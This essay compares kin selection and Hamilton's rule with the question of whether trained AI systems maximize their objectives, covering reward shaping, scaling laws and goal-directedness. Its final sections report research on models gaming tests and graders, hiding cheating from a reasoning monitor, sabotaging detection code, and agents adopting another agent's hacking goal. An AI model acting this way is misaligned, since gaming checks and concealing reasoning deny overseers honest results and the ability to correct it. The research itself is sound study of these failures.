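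The same behaviour can be altruistic in one population and not in another. In some populations of paper wasps, females that join another's nest inherit it often enough to have more offspring than they would by nesting alone. *The evolution of cooperative breeding in family groups* recounts early bird studies which found that raising younger relatives could "partly compensate" helpers for breeding later. If it compensates them only partly, helping does not satisfy Hamilton's rule unless helpers also gain something for themselves.

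*A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025) points out that biologists can detect a preference for relatives far more easily than an exchange of help that takes years. The paper also argues that returned help can contribute more to an animal's inclusive fitness than its help to relatives does. Many long-term studies may therefore have overestimated the importance of kinship, though the studies of the tits probably did not. Morinay and colleagues report that researchers looked for direct benefits to helpers in survival, later breeding and paternity, and found none of any importance.

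### Robots with known costs and benefits

In a simulation, researchers don't have to estimate r, b and c. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated small wheeled robots that push food items to a wall. A robot that delivers an item can either keep it and gain c points, or share it, which divides b points equally among the seven other robots in its group. A neural network with 33 connections controls each robot, and a separate gene sets the strength of each connection.

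Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by copying genomes. In a group of seven clones and one different robot, for example, on average three-quarters of a robot's groupmates are its clones, so r is 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran each combination in 20 populations for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points, including those it received from others. This score is neighbour-modulated fitness, although Waibel and colleagues call it inclusive fitness.

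The robots began with random genes and shared about half the food they delivered. Sharing became common in every treatment where r was greater than c/b and rare in every treatment where r was smaller. Where r equaled c/b, sharing stayed near one-half on average but drifted up in some populations and down in others, as expected if selection were neutral.

In two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, over 40 per cent of mutations changed a robot's success at collecting food by more than a quarter, and the effects of nearly 60 per cent depended on another gene. Hamilton's rule can therefore be accurate even when mutations have large effects and genes interact.

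But Waibel and colleagues designed the experiment so that the points robots gave one another simply added together. They argue that interactions between genes in one robot are conceptually similar to interactions between the behaviours of two relatives. That comparison seems too generous, because the rule fails in the synergy game when related altruists change the value of each other's help, which could not happen among these robots. The experiment shows that the rule works when costs and benefits are fixed, but fieldworkers can't be sure that they are fixed in the animals they study.

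### From one behaviour to the whole animal

A passed test is evidence of whether selection favours one behaviour over one alternative. Bourke notes that the genetic basis of the behaviour was unknown in all twelve studies. He adds that, in bees and wasps that can live either socially or alone, researchers had yet to show that social behaviour becomes more common when the rule holds and less common when it doesn't.

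Levin and Grafen say that inclusive fitness helps predict changes in gene frequency and, as a separate advantage, helps explain the design of organisms. The field tests bear mainly on the first. To show that an animal maximizes inclusive fitness, we would have to show that it had no better option, which Hamilton's rule does not require. The two squirrels that each adopted one orphan after losing their own litters satisfied the rule, with scores of 0.044 and 0.088. By Gorrell and colleagues' figures, each would have scored 0.112 by adopting two. Gorrell and colleagues could not confirm that a second orphan was still available, so the squirrels may have done the best they could.

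As Wild and West point out, inclusive fitness also covers the consequences of all an individual's traits, whereas biologists usually apply Hamilton's rule to one trait at a time. A tit could gain inclusive fitness by helping its brother and still lose some by laying too many eggs. *Kin selection in Columbian ground squirrels* comes closer to measuring a whole animal's inclusive fitness. It estimates each female's own reproduction, removes the estimated influence of her social surroundings, adds her effects on relatives, and then looks for an advantage in living near close kin. But it compares females in different situations, so it can't show whether each maximized her inclusive fitness under her own circumstances.

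Helping satisfies Hamilton's rule in the tits as a whole, but some helpers do badly. Morinay and colleagues report that 30 per cent of the pairs that received help were unrelated to the helper. Helpers at those nests reduce their own fitness and gain nothing in return. Hatchwell and colleagues suggest that selection has favoured a rule for choosing whom to help that works well on average, even though it often leads birds to help non-relatives. The birds recognize relatives by calls they learn when young, and a stricter rule might make them reject some real relatives. Like a bird that feeds a cuckoo, a tit that helps strangers could therefore be following the best available rule. To find out, researchers would need to know which other rules tits could follow and how well each would work.

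The date when tits stop breeding is a more demanding test, because a maximizer should switch to helping when helping becomes the better option. Morinay and colleagues report that tits switch late in the season, when a bird can expect to gain more by helping relatives than by nesting again. However, Hatchwell and colleagues examined 868 nesting attempts by 377 males and found that males that went on to help stopped renesting at almost the same date as those that didn't. If males were weighing the two options, we would expect those with a relative to help to stop earlier. The timing fits maximization, but it fits equally well with a simpler rule of stopping when it is too late in the year for a nest to succeed.

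## Conditions for calling a trained system a maximizer of its training objective

Developers train an AI system by making many small changes that tend to improve a score. This is similar enough to natural selection to raise Hamilton's question again, this time about whether the finished system acts as if it were maximizing the score. Grafen's proof is a useful guide because most of its parts have a counterpart in training.

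A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its response to any input. The training objective is a formula that scores those responses. It may be a loss, which should be low, or a reward, which should be high. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, a list of how much the score would change for a slight increase in each parameter. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the score, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions and receives rewards. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does.

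### From selection to training

Natural selection depends on random mutations and has no gradient to follow, but Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that a simple form of mutation and selection is equivalent to gradient descent with some random noise when the mutations are very small. In their scheme, a program adds a small random number to every parameter of one network. It keeps any change that doesn't increase the loss, and keeps a change that does with a probability that falls as the increase grows. The equivalent step size is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the program rejects changes that increase the loss. The result requires only one network, not a population. It doesn't extend to more complicated schemes, such as those in which many networks interact or mutations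 alter a network's structure.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects selection and training more generally. If parents pass on a trait unchanged, the Price equation reduces to

change in average trait = variance × slope

where the slope is the regression of relative fitness on the trait. With a variance of 0.04 and a slope of 0.5, the average rises by 0.02. A training program with a step size of 0.04 and a gradient of 0.5 also moves its parameter by 0.02. Frank shows that as the members of a population become more alike, the regression slope approaches the gradient at a single point. The full law has further terms for noise and for "bias", which includes the momentum that many training algorithms use.

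Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change". Like the Price equation, it describes each step without showing where the steps lead. To ask what a system maximizes, we also need counterparts for the other parts of the proof:

| Grafen's proof | Training |
|---|---|
| Change in gene frequencies | Update to the parameters |
| Feasible strategies | Policies the system can express |
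| Situations and their probabilities | Training inputs and how often each occurs |
| Expected relative inclusive fitness effect | Expected score |
| No potential for selection | No available change improves the expected score |

Training corresponds only partly to natural selection. A population contains competing variants, whereas training usually changes one network, so two of Grafen's requirements hold automatically: all individuals face the same problem, and at equilibrium they all do equally well. Training also doesn't depend on a useful mutation arising, because the gradient shows which small changes will help.

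The most important difference is that developers write the objective down in advance. Hamilton and Grafen had to work out which quantity selection tends to increase, and they needed additivity and actor's control to show that it was inclusive fitness. In training, the program calculates each update from the objective itself, so the most disputed part of the biological argument disappears. Other requirements remain. We can reasonably call a trained system a maximizer of its training objective if:

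1. the objective stays the same during training;
2. no available change would improve the expected score, relative to a stated set of alternatives;
3. the claim covers only the training distribution, meaning the inputs used in training and their frequencies;
4. the score depends on what the system controls;
5. the evidence rules out other quantities that would explain the same behaviour.

### Learning when to hide

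The problem of the animal near the reeds can be turned into a training task. A program chooses between eating and hiding, and its score is the animal's payoff. Let h_L be its probability of hiding when the reeds are loud and h_Q its probability of hiding when they are quiet. With the payoffs and probabilities used earlier, the expected score is

0.9786 + 0.0054h_L - 0.084h_Q

so the gradient is 0.0054 for h_L and -0.084 for h_Q. Suppose the program starts by hiding half the time and adds the gradient to these two probabilities at each step. It stops hiding from quiet reeds after 6 steps, but takes 93 steps to reach the point where it always hides from loud ones. Its score is then 0.984, the highest possible. If the developers stopped after 10 steps, it would still eat near loud reeds about 45 per cent of the time.

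A program without a microphone, like the deaf animal, learns to eat all the time and scores 0.9786. Both programs achieve the highest expected score possible with the policies they can express.

In this problem, if no small change improves a program, no large change does either. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Their scores can have many peaks, and the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings, so training can stop at a low peak, much as a population can resist every small mutation but not a large one. A developer might have good evidence that no nearby set of parameters does better and still know very little about the best possible policy.

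Suppose the developers move the trained program to a place where the probabilities of a predator being near and far are swapped when the reeds are quiet. The reeds are quiet and a predator is near 60 per cent of the time overall, and the reeds are quiet and a predator is far 10 per cent of the time. The trained program now scores 0.879, while always hiding scores 0.90. Even a program that chose at random would average 0.887. The trained program's parameters haven't changed, but it maximized the score only on the training distribution.

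### Moving objectives and shared control

Lehmann and Rousset describe the goalposts of survival and reproduction as "shifting as evolution proceeds", because an animal's neighbours evolve too. Something similar happens in self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself. As the system improves, so does its opponent, and a policy that won most games early in training may lose most of them later. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, the system can keep changing without getting better overall. Whether its final policy is a best response to itself is a separate question from whether it maximizes a fixed score.

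The objective can also change during training if the grader is itself a trained model that developers retrain along the way. To build such a grader, developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a model to predict their choices. They then use its predictions as the reward. If they don't retrain the grader, the objective stays fixed, but it still includes any mistakes in the grader's predictions, so a system that maximizes it may not give the responses people would prefer.

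Self-play also makes it less clear what the system controls. Suppose one network plays both sides of the altruism game described earlier. If the training program adjusts each player's behaviour while treating its partner's as fixed, selfishness always improves the score, and both players end up with 5. If it changes the shared parameters and measures the score after both players have changed, altruism improves the score, and both end up with 11. The second method treats the players as clones, with a relatedness of one. Before saying that the network maximizes its score, we have to specify whether it controls its partner's behaviour.

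A system can also have no influence on its score. If a forecasting program got a reward for every warm day regardless of what it predicted, all its policies would have the same expected score, so it would be a maximizer only in the sense that it could not do worse.

### Rewards with the same best policy

Even when a policy is the best available, the training objective may not be the only quantity it maximizes. Okasha and Martens found the same problem in biology, where several utility functions lead to the same behaviour in an additive game.

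Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of rewards that share their best policies. Give each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The best policies stay the same whatever potentials we choose.

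This is easiest to see when γ is one. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching a customer and loses one for every street it uses. A route of three streets scores 7 and a route of five scores 5. Now say the starting point has a potential of 4 and the customer's door has a potential of zero. The robot gains each junction's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so the potentials add -4 to the score of any route. The scores become 3 and 1, and the shorter route is still better by two points.

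Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of change is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number. Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle-riding agent that went in circles because its reward was badly designed. With γ equal to one, a potential-based bonus would sum to zero over each full circle.

Within a single environment, many more rewards have the same best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart by seeing optimal behaviour. In the reed problem, for example, a reward of 1 for hiding from loud reeds or eating near quiet ones, and 0 otherwise, has the same best policy as the original payoffs. But when the probabilities change, the original payoffs make hiding best everywhere, while this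 reward still makes it best to eat near quiet reeds.

A rival reward can even match the original's average for every action in training. Eating near quiet reeds originally pays 1.05 if the predator is far and 0.84 if it is near, which averages 1.02. A rival that pays 0.99 and 1.20 instead also averages 1.02. After the swap, eating near quiet reeds averages 0.87 on the original payoffs and 1.17 on the rival ones. Hiding averages 0.90, so the original now favors hiding and the rival favors eating. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, then for any values we choose, some rival agrees with the original in training but gives those values in a new environment to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

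Watching a system learn doesn't necessarily show which objective it is maximizing. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives a potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with different estimates of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

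A system's mistakes can be more informative than its correct choices. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, its errors are evidence of the relative sizes of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that this evidence rules out many alternative reward functions, though not those that give the same average rewards as the original. They suggest using evidence from several environments to rule out more.

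Identifying the reward uniquely is often unnecessary. Developers who only want good behaviour in the training environment can ignore other reward functions that have the same best policy there. These alternatives matter when someone uses the claim that a system maximizes its training objective to predict its behaviour in other environments.

### Acting as if and having a goal

The trained program in the reed problem acts as if it were maximizing the animal's payoff, but it contains only two probabilities. A different program might store the payoffs, estimate from experience how often predators are near, and calculate the best action. Both would behave the same way in the training environment. After the swap, with enough experience of the new conditions, the second program could calculate that it should always hide, while the first would need more training.

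Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents generally won't have reward as their main goal. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which use reward to make some actions more likely in some situations. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever processes led the robot to recognize rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, since training never strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of reward.

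Turner argues that selecting for a quantity isn't enough to produce something that pursues it, in reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that have it as their goal. Selection for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects equally for reaching that object and for reaching red objects.

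Turner's claim is different from Hamilton's and does not contradict it. In the essay, a "reward optimizer" is an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. It need not represent reward internally. During training, reward and success usually occur together, so the agent rarely faces this choice. An agent could therefore do as well as possible on the training distribution without being a reward optimizer, just as a bird can follow the best available feeding rule and still raise a cuckoo.

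The comparison with evolution shows that training an agent for reward need not make reward its goal, but it doesn't show how often training does produce that goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that they require far more exploration than is possible in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner offers arguments rather than experiments, and accepts that reward may become a secondary goal, as it seems to be for some people.

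### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if this helps us predict its behaviour. They compare a prediction that the system acts at random with one that it tends to choose actions with higher utility. The second prediction includes a number for how reliably the system chooses such actions, which they set to fit the behaviour as well as possible. They measure goal-directedness by how much the second prediction improves on the first in the average logarithm of the predicted probability.

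In one example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. Predicting its moves at random gives an average log probability of ln 0.5 = -0.69, and the best goal-based prediction gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = -0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, as would any system that couldn't affect the outcome.

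In the reed problem, the trained program scores 0.69 on this measure on the training distribution, which is the maximum. After the swap, its score falls to 0.18, or to -0.18 if we use a negative sign for systems that do worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could. They acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to changes in the environment and think that tests in altered environments might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

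The choice of outcomes to measure also matters. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. We therefore can't tell from the measure alone whether the intermediate outcome is an end or a means.

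A system can also do badly because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by measuring how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score - random score) / (best score with its abilities - random score)

In the original reed problem, random choice scores 0.9393. A program that can hear but always eats has a goal-directedness of (0.9786 - 0.9393) / (0.984 - 0.9393) = 0.88. A program that can't hear and behaves the same way has a goal-directedness of 1.

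Everitt and colleagues tested language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it could measure any number of times with an inaccurate instrument. The models often took too few measurements. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Newer models have since replaced them. The test measured how well models pursued a goal stated in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that a model failed to maximize its training objective.

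In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it found its way across a grid. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. After they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This looks like pursuit of something that usually accompanies success, but the prompt's explanation of what keys were for might also account for it.

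Arghal and colleagues then trained simple programs to read the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the model's planned moves. Most of the model's actions were consistent with this map. This is evidence that the model represents the goal in its prompt, but not that it represents the objective OpenAI used in training. The paper argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify goals, partly because a system with other goals might behave well when doing so serves those goals.

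*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an observer can use a system's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new environments, even if the system acts on beliefs and goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. That seems too strong for a test that specifies the utility function, outcomes and environment in advance, although the result then applies only to the function, outcomes and environment specified.

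Researchers still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to let them measure either in an AI system, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). The survey describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal given to them by another AI agent, which was to hack the website Hugging Face. Knowing a system's training objective would not be enough to identify a goal acquired this way.

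## Populations and training runs that have not reached equilibrium

Grafen's proof that organisms maximize inclusive fitness applies only to populations at equilibrium. Few real populations are known to be at equilibrium, and developers usually stop training an AI system while its score is still improving. Before equilibrium, biologists can use inclusive fitness to tell which small changes selection favours, but not how far an organism is from the best behaviour available to it.

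### The streetcar and its stops

Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, explains how the temporary stops of Hammerstein's evolutionary streetcar differ from its final one. An equilibrium is internally stable if the alleles already in the population return to it after a small disturbance, and externally stable if no new allele can invade. Both kinds of stop are internally stable, but only the final one is externally stable.

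The sickle-cell equilibrium, with a mean fitness of 0.83, is only internally stable. Carriers of a new allele that gave malaria resistance without anaemia would have a fitness of 1. The allele would at first become 1/0.83 = 1.2 times as common each generation, and it would eventually replace both existing alleles.

The allele has to arise before selection can spread it. Suppose the right mutation happens once in every 100 million copies of the gene. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies, so the mutation appears about once in 5,000 generations. Even a new allele with a 20 per cent advantage disappears by chance about two times in three while it is still rare. The expected wait for one that survives is therefore about 16,000 generations, or some 400,000 years. In a population of a million, it would be about 160 generations.

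Van Cleve reviews proofs by Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others that any behaviour at an externally stable equilibrium is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that does better than any rare alternative. This holds even when two genes with recombination control the behaviour, the kind of case Moran had used against the claim that mean fitness rises. But the proofs assume a large population, two possible behaviours, and mutations rare enough for each to settle before the next arrives. They also don't show that a population will reach such an equilibrium. When traits vary continuously, some strategies, called "Garden of Eden" phenotypes, resist every mutant but can't evolve, because populations close to them evolve away.

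A population may also acquire new constraints as it evolves. *Elastic, not plastic species* describes a hypothetical species in which sexual selection favours larger bodies, which have trouble losing heat. Alleles that improve cooling but harm the animal in other ways become more common. If a new allele then improves cooling without side effects, bodies grow larger still, and the harmful cooling alleles spread again. The paper argues that such constraints might build up faster than mutations remove them, but nobody knows which happens faster in nature.

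### Populations that never arrive

Selection has little effect on very small differences in fitness. According to *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, it can't eliminate a harmful variant unless the disadvantage exceeds the power of random drift, which is 1/N when individuals carry one copy of each gene, where N is the effective population size. If N is 10,000, selection can't reliably remove a variant that lowers fitness by less than 0.01 per cent.

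Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, show how drift and mutation can keep a trait away from its optimum permanently, even in a constant environment. In their model of asexual organisms, the long-run average of a trait is

(κ × optimum + neutral value) / (κ + 1)

where the neutral value is what mutation would produce without selection, and κ measures how tightly selection holds the trait compared with mutation and drift. If the optimum is 500, the neutral value is 91 and κ is 9, the trait averages 459. More time would not bring it any closer.

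Adaptation can also continue for a very long time in a constant environment. Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988, moving one-hundredth of each culture to fresh medium every day. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 competitions used to test nine of these populations. Fitness rose in all nine between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1 per cent. Of two curves fitted to earlier data, one with an upper limit had predicted a rise of 1.3 per cent, and one that keeps rising ever more slowly had predicted 3.9 per cent. Sixty thousand human generations would take about 1.5 million years, so a biologist who assumes that a species has reached its optimum needs a reason to think it had less left to gain than these bacteria.

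Outside the laboratory, the optimum moves. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, each with an optimum that shifted steadily in one direction. They took the populations' heritability, mutation and other characteristics from studies of natural species. Only 5.1 per cent of the populations kept up with the optimum for the full 240,000 generations, and these typically changed by 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. Half of the populations went extinct within 141 generations.

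A population can evolve toward its optimum in every generation and still fall further behind if the optimum moves faster. If a population starts at the optimum and moves by 0.03 standard deviations per generation while the optimum moves by 0.05, after 100 generations the population has changed by 3 standard deviations and is 2 short of the optimum. A fieldworker who saw only the change might conclude that the population was adapting well.

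Great tits need to lay early enough for their chicks to hatch when caterpillars are plentiful, and in the Netherlands the best laying date has been moving since at least the 1970s. *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope* (Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser 2018) reports on one population studied from 1973 to 2016. As the caterpillar peak shifted relative to the temperatures the birds use as a cue, strong selection on laying date appeared in the middle third of the study. It later weakened, possibly because the best date began to vary more from year to year.

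### Why developers stop training early

A training run has converged when more training would no longer noticeably improve the score. Developers of large language models deliberately stop before then. These models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is high when they give the correct token a low probability.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps was close to

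(N₀/N)^0.076 + (S₀/S)^0.76

where N₀ and S₀ are constants. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is the excess due to stopping early. Computing cost is roughly proportional to N × S, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and a longer run. The loss is lowest when the excess is 0.076/0.76, or one-tenth, of the first term. Training the same model ten times longer would cut the excess from 10 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, but a larger model would make better use of the computing power.

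In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that most large models of the time had been trained on too little data. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* gives their rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter, which they followed in training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule was meant to make good use of a fixed amount of compute, not to train a model to convergence.

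Developers now train small models for much longer than that, because small models are cheaper to run. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected published figures for 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among standard models with one to ten billion parameters. Their formula for the loss, fitted to smaller models, implies that the loss of a one-billion-parameter model would end about 13 per cent above its limit with 20 tokens per parameter, and about 2 per cent above it with 1,040.

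By this measure, many small models are now close to the best average score for their size and design, but this is not an equilibrium. In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues gradually reduced the step size to zero, as developers commonly do, so the parameters stopped changing whether or not the model could still improve. A finished run is like a population in which mutation has stopped; it may still be far from the point where no mutation could improve it. Because the loss is an average, a model whose loss is 2 per cent above its limit could also do very badly on rare inputs.

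### The path that gradient descent takes

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows that an unfinished training run has often departed from gradient flow, the steepest route to a low loss. Following gradient flow exactly would require infinitely small steps. Real steps have a finite size η, and if the loss curves too sharply, a step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the other side than it started. On a simple bowl, this happens when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

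A loss with two parameters, x and y, shows what follows:

loss = ½yx²

Here x is the distance from the valley floor and y is how sharply the walls curve. With η = 0.01, the critical curvature is 200. Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 210. Each step multiplies x by 1 - 0.01y, which is -1.1 at first, so the system bounces from wall to wall with growing swings and the loss rises. But each step also lowers y by 0.005x², on either wall. After 35 steps the swings reach 15, y falls below 200, and the swings begin to shrink. Training ends on the valley floor with y at about 189. Gradient flow from the same start would also reach zero loss, but it would go almost straight to the floor and leave y at 210.

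Cohen and colleagues describe the same pattern in real neural networks. In one run with η = 0.01, the curvature rose to 200 after about 2,900 steps and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. This is called the edge of stability. The "central flow" is an equation for the smoothed path of training that includes the effect of the swings. It accurately predicted the long-term course of training in several kinds of network, and the loss along it always falls. An earlier theory of "implicit regularization", an algorithm's unstated tendency toward some solutions, added a penalty for steep gradients to the loss. Cohen and colleagues find that this theory helps slightly when training is stable but fails at the edge of stability.

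Their experiments compute each step from all the training data, whereas developers of large models use a small random sample for each step. Others have seen similar behaviour with samples, but finding a central flow for that case is still an open problem.

These results show that the objective alone doesn't determine which system we get. When many parameter settings score equally well, the step size and the algorithm help determine which one training reaches, and the resulting system may behave differently from the others on inputs outside the training data. The results don't show that training optimizes a different objective, since the loss still falls in the long run.

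### The argument from human behaviour

Several writers on AI risk have used human evolution as evidence about what training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes evolution as an optimizer that produced another optimizer, the human brain, which has its own goals. Selection favoured inclusive fitness, but people want food, sex and comfort. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could likewise produce a system that pursues a proxy, a goal that was only correlated with a high score.

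Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that human desires served inclusive fitness fairly well until people became capable enough to satisfy them in new ways, such as sex with contraception. He expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), using examples such as the taste for sugar, which led people to invent calorie-free sweeteners.

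In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects to comparing evolution with AI training. Evolution acts on genes, which build a brain's learning machinery and its basic rewards, and most of what a person learns is lost when they die. Training adjusts the system that acts, so Pope thinks it is more like learning during a lifetime. Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on far more knowledge than genes can carry. AI developers already pass on what earlier systems learned, so Pope argues that we shouldn't expect the same sudden jump.

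Pope's objection seems strong against using human history to predict how fast AI will change or how often training will go wrong. It is weaker against Turner's more modest claim that selecting for a quantity need not produce something that pursues it, because one example is enough to establish that claim.

But it isn't clear what humans are an example of, because contraception has at least three possible explanations. One is that selection may not have finished. The contraceptive pill has been available only since 1960, about three generations. Pagel and colleagues cite fruit flies that changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation under intense artificial selection. Even at that rate, the human desire for children would have shifted by only 0.6 standard deviations.

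Alternatively, the environment may have changed. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was usually enough to produce children, so people could have been close to the best available behaviour then and far from it now.

Or people may never have had inclusive fitness as a goal, even when their behaviour served it. How people respond to new information helps test this. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate sperm or eggs once they learned they could, but few people are. This suggests that people lack the goal, not just the information needed to achieve it.

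All three explanations are probably true of humans, but in an AI system one can be true without the others. The program that learned when to hide from a predator had not finished learning after 10 steps, did badly after full training once its developers changed the odds, and never represented the payoff. More training in the original conditions would fix only the first problem.

### Models that game their graders

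The clearest evidence about what trained systems pursue comes from cases where a system can score well without producing a good result. Developers often train language models to write code by rewarding them when their code passes tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model in training found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. One was to make the program exit before all the tests had run, and this trick spread across many tasks until OpenAI fixed the flaw that allowed it. When the researchers penalized the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned to hide them there and kept cheating.

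The cheating was a failure from the developers' point of view, but it raised the score used in training. If the objective is the reward as the program calculates it, training was improving the model on its objective, and the tests were a proxy only for what OpenAI wanted.

Cheating on a new grader is different because that grader's score was never the training objective. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported such cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated and returned that. The model cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks and 0.7 per cent of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR suggests that the rates differ partly because models could see the scoring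 code in the first set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures cheating by changing tests to contradict a model's instructions, so that the model can pass only by disobeying them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of cases in one version of the benchmark. Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on some tasks, which we wouldn't expect of a system whose only goal was to pass.

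These results are consistent with either a learned tendency to get high scores from whatever grader is present, which is a proxy for the original reward, or a collection of tricks that the models use when a situation resembles training. Neither amounts to maximization, because the models passed up many chances to cheat, and nobody has shown that they did as well as they could when they did cheat.

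An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the score can't be used to tell which tendency a model has learned. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. In another run, the researchers used the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable. That model cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75 to 90 per cent lower.
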